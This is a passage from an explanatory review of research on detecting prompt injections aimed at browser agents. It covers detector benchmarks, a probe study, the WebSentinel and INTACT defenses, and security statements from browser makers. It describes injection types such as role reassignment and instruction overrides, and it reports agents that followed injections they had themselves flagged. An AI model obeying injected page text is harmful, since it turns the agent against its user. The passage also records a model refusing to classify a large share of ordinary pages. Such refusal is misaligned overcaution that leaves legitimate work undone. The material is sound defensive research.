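BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong label, which grows as the detector assigns that label a higher probability. The last term penalizes the detector unless the attacked page outscores its clean copy by at least the margin $m$. Softplus, $\ln(1 + e^z)$ for an input $z$, makes this penalty shrink gradually as the gap widens. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the gap matters compared with the labels. For the text detector, $m$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.75.

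Suppose the detector scores the clean copy of the kettle page at 1.8, because of its descaling instructions, and the attacked copy at 2.0. It has labelled both as attacks, and the gap of 0.2 is smaller than the margin, so the total penalty is 1.68. If the clean copy's score drops to −1, the penalty falls to 0.28. The descaling instructions appear in both copies, so they can't help the detector widen the gap. However, Chen and colleagues don't report results for a detector trained without the last term, so its contribution is unknown.

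The text detector scores overlapping 512-token windows of a page and uses the highest score. The screenshot detector scores a thumbnail of the whole page and overlapping strips of the page, and also uses the highest score.

### Scores in four views

The researchers compared the text detector with 16 other models. The table compares BrowseSafe-Guard with the general model that had the highest F1 and the leading model that had the fewest false alarms.

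| View | BrowseSafe-Guard: F1 | False-positive rate | GPT-6 Astra: F1 | False-positive rate | Claude Opus 5.5: F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 98.3 | 1.4% | 91.6 | 14.3% | 86.5 | 4.0% |
| Markdown | 93.3 | 7.4% | 91.3 | 15.1% | 84.9 | 3.8% |
| Accessibility tree | 93.0 | 5.8% | 91.6 | 13.8% | 84.4 | 4.8% |
| Screenshot | 93.3 | 6.1% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

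BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector, leads GPT-6 Astra mainly because it raises fewer false alarms. The published accuracies imply that GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of attacks in Markdown and 96% in the accessibility tree, compared with 94% and 92% for BrowseSafe-Guard. BrowseSafe-Guard caught more only in HTML. Opus 5.5 rarely flagged a clean page but missed 20% to 23% of attacks, depending on the view of the page.

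Claude Fable 5.1 is harder to score because it refused to classify a quarter or more of the pages. On HTML, it refused 42% of the attacked pages and 18% of the clean ones. Counting each refusal as an alarm raises its false-positive rate on HTML from 6.5% to 23.6%.

The detection instructions also seem to affect the false alarm rate. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the pages during construction, and the researchers discarded pairs whose clean copy looked like an attack. Given the detection instructions, the same model still flagged 21% to 28% of the remaining clean copies.

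Scanning 1,000 pages with BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 in rented computing time, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models.

Only four general models took the screenshot test, none of them among the strongest.

| Detector | Best F1 on text | F1 on screenshots | False-positive rate on screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 | 93.3 | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83.2 | 78.7 | 28.1% |
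| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78.4 | 37.5 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | not tested | 34.5 | 12.5% |

GPT-5.4 nano's F1 was about half as high on screenshots as on text, while Flash-Lite's was only a few points lower. A model's score on text is therefore a poor predictor of how well it detects injections in screenshots.

### Attacks that one view reveals and another misses

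A detector can also catch an injection in one text view of a page and miss it in another. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, caught 73.7% of the attacks in its best view and 87.7% in at least one of the three text views. For DeepSeek V3.1, the same difference was 9.4 percentage points.

Scanning every view also adds false alarms, and Chen and colleagues report no false-positive rate for the combined scan. GPT-OSS flagged 30% of clean pages in HTML, 15% in Markdown and 35% in the accessibility tree. Scanning all three views would therefore flag at least 35% of clean pages, or about 61% if the errors are independent.

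The loss of recall in Markdown depended on the type of attack. Recall dropped by 14 to 16 points for three types, including text that gives the model a new role and text that overrides the user's preferences, but by only 4 points for injections that openly tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Conversion preserved the wording in every case, so the detectors must have been using other information to recognise the less obvious attacks. Some of the drop may have occurred because the researchers cut Markdown pages off at 40,000 characters, which could have removed some injections from the longest pages.

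### Flagging an injection and following it

Fifteen of the models also acted as agents on the attacked pages. They followed 11,035 injections in total, and in 74% of those cases the same model had flagged the injection in the separate detection test.

Models with similar detection rates differed widely in how often they followed injections they had flagged. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each flagged 97% to 98% of the attacked Markdown pages. GPT-5.5 both flagged and followed the injection on 2.0% of pages, while Sonnet 5 did so on 19.7%, Opus 5.5 on 15.8% and GPT-6 Astra on 1.6%.

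For these figures, the judge, another language model, counted any movement towards the injected instruction, such as repeating a link or adopting a tone requested only in the injection. The figures therefore don't measure successful attacks. In a different test, which counted an attack only if it achieved the attacker's whole goal, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 2.05% of tasks.

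A developer can still use such a model as a detector by running the check separately and withholding any flagged page from the agent. This is safer than relying on the agent to ignore hidden instructions that it could recognise.

### Cases missing from BrowseSafe++

BrowseSafe++ requires every injection to appear in all four views, so it can't measure what an attacker gains by hiding one from a single view. When Chen and colleagues checked the remaining live-site pages against this requirement, they discarded about 30% of them, some for other reasons, such as a clean copy that still looked suspicious.

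About 90% of the injections in BrowseSafe++ are in paragraphs, posts, shared documents, messages or code-hosting pages. Only 8% are in places such as comments, attributes and text hidden by styling. This doesn't contradict the Common Crawl study, which found most injections where visitors couldn't see them, because BrowseSafe++ required the text to appear in a screenshot, which favors visible text. BrowseSafe++ also started with pages that an agent had read, so it would have missed the HTTP headers that held half of the injections in the crawl. Some of the 8% are puzzling, because neither comments nor hidden text should appear in a screenshot. Those labels may record where an injection was first found.

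The way the researchers found attacks may also raise the detectors' measured recall. The benchmark leaves out any live-site injection that both the earlier detector and the search for suspicious phrases missed, or that the three models voting on each page rejected. One of those models, GPT-5.5, was also one of the models tested. In addition, 96% of the injections were classed as explicit, whereas disguised wording was among the hardest to detect in the original BrowseSafe.

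BrowseSafe-Guard also had the advantage of training on 29,500 pairs made in the same way as the test pages. The general models received only written instructions, which referred to HTML even when the input was Markdown or a screenshot. The original BrowseSafe detector did noticeably worse when attackers put their text in kinds of places that weren't in its training data, and the new detector might too. The researchers recorded when each injection appeared, so someone could train a detector on older attacks and test it on newer ones, but the published scores don't separate attacks by date.

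Most of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. That gives them access to real attacks that outsiders rarely see, but also a commercial interest in how well the detector performs.

Attacks against agents succeeded much more often after revision. BrowseSafe-Guard reduced the final success rate only from 94% to 84% for the one agent it protected.

### Recognising an attack or just an addition

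Each clean copy in BrowseSafe++ omits the injection without replacing it, so a detector might learn to detect inserted text regardless of its meaning. In about a quarter of the pairs, for example, the injection isn't in any language used on the rest of the page. This mismatch can help a detector catch real attacks, but it could also lead it to flag a harmless page written in two languages.

Li and colleagues showed this problem in June 2026 with a hidden-state probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that handles text and images, and replayed 80 recorded web tasks. In one step of each task, they added an injection as a banner on the screenshot, as text in the accessibility tree or as text in a tool's reply. They trained the probe on 48 tasks and tested it on 20.

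For banners, the probe ranked a random attacked step above a random clean one 99.8% of the time. The researchers then replaced the malicious text but kept the banner's position, font and colours. In the table, 0.5 means the probe does no better than chance.

| Content of the banner | Separated from clean pages | Separated from the malicious banner |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | does not apply |
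| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Ordinary interface instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe was as good at separating gibberish banners from clean pages as it was at separating attack banners from clean pages, and it couldn't tell the two kinds of banner apart. It had mostly learned to detect banners containing text. The score of 0.718 for ordinary instructions suggests that meaning may have had some effect, but the researchers used only five such instructions.

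The probe did worse on text, scoring 0.705 for the accessibility tree and 0.771 for tool replies. To catch 95% of the attacks, it would have had to flag 75% of the clean steps for the tree and 84% for tool replies.

These two results are unusually useful for comparing web pages with other inputs because the model, the tasks and the kind of detector are the same. But they don't show that hidden instructions are harder to detect in page text. There were only 20 test tasks, and the 95% confidence intervals mostly overlap, at 0.600 to 0.818 for the tree and 0.630 to 0.902 for tool replies.

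The simple measurements that beat this probe on text wouldn't help a real detector, because it has no clean version of the page to compare lengths with. When Li and colleagues compared the malicious text with harmless text of similar length, the probe usually scored the harmless text higher.

BrowseSafe-Guard works differently and may have learned more about what an injection means. Researchers could test this by adding harmless text of similar length to each clean copy, where the injection would be.

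### Checking a passage against the rest of the page

The *WebInject* attack, described earlier, redraws the page without changing its words. Some of the same researchers later built *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a detector that looks for the code responsible. It first picks out the parts of a page's source code that an attacker might have altered. It looks for eight types, including forms, duplicated elements, pop-ups, comments, emails and code that alters pixels. Fixed rules find most of these, but pop-ups vary too much in design, so GPT-4o looks for them.

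GPT-4o then examines each part alongside a shortened copy of the page and checks whether the part duplicates something already there, requests sensitive data, or contains misleading or coercive instructions. If the kettle page already had a box for the customer's email address, a duplicate box would be suspicious even if politely worded. WebSentinel flags the page if any part fails and identifies that part, so a site owner could remove one bad comment and keep the rest.

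The WebSentinel paper tested its detector on 3,698 attacked pages and 1,252 clean ones. It compared the detector with several others, including PromptArmor, which also used GPT-4o but classified each page as a whole.

| Attack | Attacked pages | Missed by PromptArmor | Missed by WebSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA | 2,542 | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Pop-up | 216 | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| WASP | 84 | 8.3% | 0% |
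| WebInject | 712 | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| VPI | 144 | 20.1% | 0.7% |

WebSentinel's reported accuracy is 99.1%, compared with 87.1% for PromptArmor, the best earlier detector. Those figures match a plain average over ten groups of pages, which gives the 84 WASP pages as much weight as the 2,542 EIA pages. If every page counted equally, PromptArmor's accuracy would be about 93% and WebSentinel's about 99%, which would halve the gap.

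PromptArmor's results also suggest that a page's source code can make detection easier. In WAInjectBench, PromptArmor received only short pieces of text and caught none of EIA's segments that lacked an explicit instruction. Here it received whole pages and caught 98% of the EIA attacks. It also caught 89% of the WebInject pages, while the best image detector in WAInjectBench caught only 13% of that attack's screenshots. The samples differed, but higher detection rates make sense because the source code includes the added form or the redrawing instructions.

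Without the page as input to its second step, WebSentinel missed 50% of EIA pages instead of 1%, and wrongly flagged 55% of related clean pages instead of 1%. When it judged the whole page without first picking out suspicious parts, it missed 62% and flagged 40% of clean pages. But PromptArmor judged whole pages with the same model and missed only 1.8% of EIA attacks. The ablation therefore shows that WebSentinel's own instructions work well only when there is a specific passage to examine, but not that every detector needs one.

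The eight types of page part match the five attacks in the test, which probably makes the results too optimistic. An injection in an ordinary paragraph, the most common placement in BrowseSafe++, doesn't fit any of the eight types. Several rules also depend on how particular sites are coded. None of the clean pages contained a duplicated element or code that alters pixels, so the test doesn't measure how often WebSentinel would flag a harmless page that has either.

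Wang and colleagues also ran a small test in which software revised VPI's injections up to 20 times to evade detection. The share that WebSentinel missed rose from 0.7% to 2.0%. They leave stronger attempts at evasion to future work.

### Limiting what a page's text can cause

A defense can also protect an agent without recognising the injection. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a system called INTACT that uses rules browsers already follow. Under these rules, a link can open a page and a form can send data, but a paragraph can do neither, regardless of its wording.

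INTACT first tracks who created or changed each element on the page. A browser normally treats everything in the main document as the site's own, even if an advertiser's script wrote it. On 1,270 home pages, this standard method attributed an average of 10.0% of elements to third parties, while INTACT attributed 22.7%. The standard method missed 59% of third-party elements and 90% of those that accept typed text. INTACT records which script made each change, whereas Prismata, described earlier, uses a language model to infer authorship from clues on the page.

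The model then plans the user's task one element at a time. It receives the request, the current element's code and a list of earlier actions, but no text from other elements. Ordinary software ties each decision to the current element, rejects any action that the element doesn't support, and asks the user before acting on a third-party element. If an advertiser's sentence on the kettle page told the agent to press the basket button, it could affect only the decision about its own element, which is text and can't be pressed.

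The isolation is incomplete because, to save time, the model first reads larger sections of the page to choose where to work. An attacker's text can make it choose the wrong section, causing the task to fail.

To test the INTACT defense with an agent that wouldn't resist, Iqbal inserted attacks into 1,091 real pages and told the model to obey injected instructions. An ordinary planner that read the whole page followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got through, and each of those could at most produce a request for the user's consent. Because the model was told to obey, the 73.1% doesn't estimate how often a normal agent would be misled.

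Protection was strongest when the attacker wanted the agent to act on a part of the page other than the attacker's own element. Of these attacks, 8 of 545 got through, compared with 132 of 546 when the attacker's own element was the target. Most of those 132 led the agent to propose clicking a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form, and a user might approve the click without noticing anything wrong.

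INTACT would have requested consent in only 112 of the 1,091 tasks without an attack. How much it reduces usefulness is less certain, because the same language model made and rated the plans, and nobody carried them out. The model rated the ordinary plan suitable and INTACT's not suitable in 3.7% of tasks. It rated 10.0% of INTACT's plans clearly unsuitable, compared with 4.9% of the ordinary ones.

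Planning also took a median of 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary planner. Iqbal estimates that running many of the model's calls at once would cut this to about 12.5 seconds, but hasn't built that version.

INTACT trusts everything the site itself delivers, which on many shopping sites would include customer reviews. It would keep a review's text from affecting decisions about other elements. But if the review contained a harmful link, INTACT would treat the link as the site's own and wouldn't ask before following it.

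### What browser makers promise

Browser makers use detectors too, but they describe them as one protection among several. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025), a member of Chrome's security team, explains that a classifier checks every page Chrome's agent reads. It runs while the main model is planning and can stop an action based on content it judges to be an attack. Parker writes that the classifier "cannot flag everything" that might influence the model.

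Chrome therefore limits the agent in ways that don't depend on spotting the injection. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects each action based on whether it serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but none of the page's untrusted text, so an injection can't reach it directly. But this also gives it less context for its decision, which matters when a click could mean several things.

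Chrome also restricts the agent to origins (roughly, websites) that are relevant to the task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The version Chrome launched tracked only the second list. The agent needs the user's approval before it opens certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password. It should also pause before making a purchase or sending a message, although Parker says only that it "will try to."

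Origin restrictions can't distinguish between authors on the same site. Chrome can hide an advertisement from the agent if it sits in its own frame, but Iqbal points out that when a third party's script writes text into the main page, that text has the site's origin and passes the check. A customer's review on a shop page would also pass.

*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) lists the critic, the restriction to relevant sites and human approval as the main protections for Chrome's business customers. It says the critic vetoes an action if an injection tries to hijack the agent, but gives no success rate. Neither Google post reports the recall or false-positive rate of Chrome's classifier, so outsiders can't compare it with BrowseSafe-Guard or WebSentinel.

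OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams and says it is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The company trains a model to find new attacks on its browser agent, then trains the agent to resist them. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of sites when the task allows, to read confirmation requests carefully and to give narrow instructions. A request to handle a whole inbox however the agent thinks best gives an attacker more opportunity than a request to draft one reply.

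A separate safeguard from OpenAI stops the agent from quietly leaking a user's data in a web address it opens. The company says the safeguard doesn't establish that a page's content is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

In its Chrome extension, Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters Claude's input and lets users control which sites Claude can access. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection" and that a 1% attack success rate is still a meaningful risk. At that rate, an agent that encountered 100 injections would have a 63% chance of following at least one, if the outcomes were independent.

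Newer models do better on Anthropic's own test. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (August 2026) reports that no attack in the company's initial evaluation succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even with the detectors switched off. Anthropic first developed that evaluation for the extension's pilot, so it may not represent newer attacks. In the red-team browser test described earlier, some attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded when it had no additional protections. Anthropic still recommends against using the extension on pages with regulated data, such as medical records.
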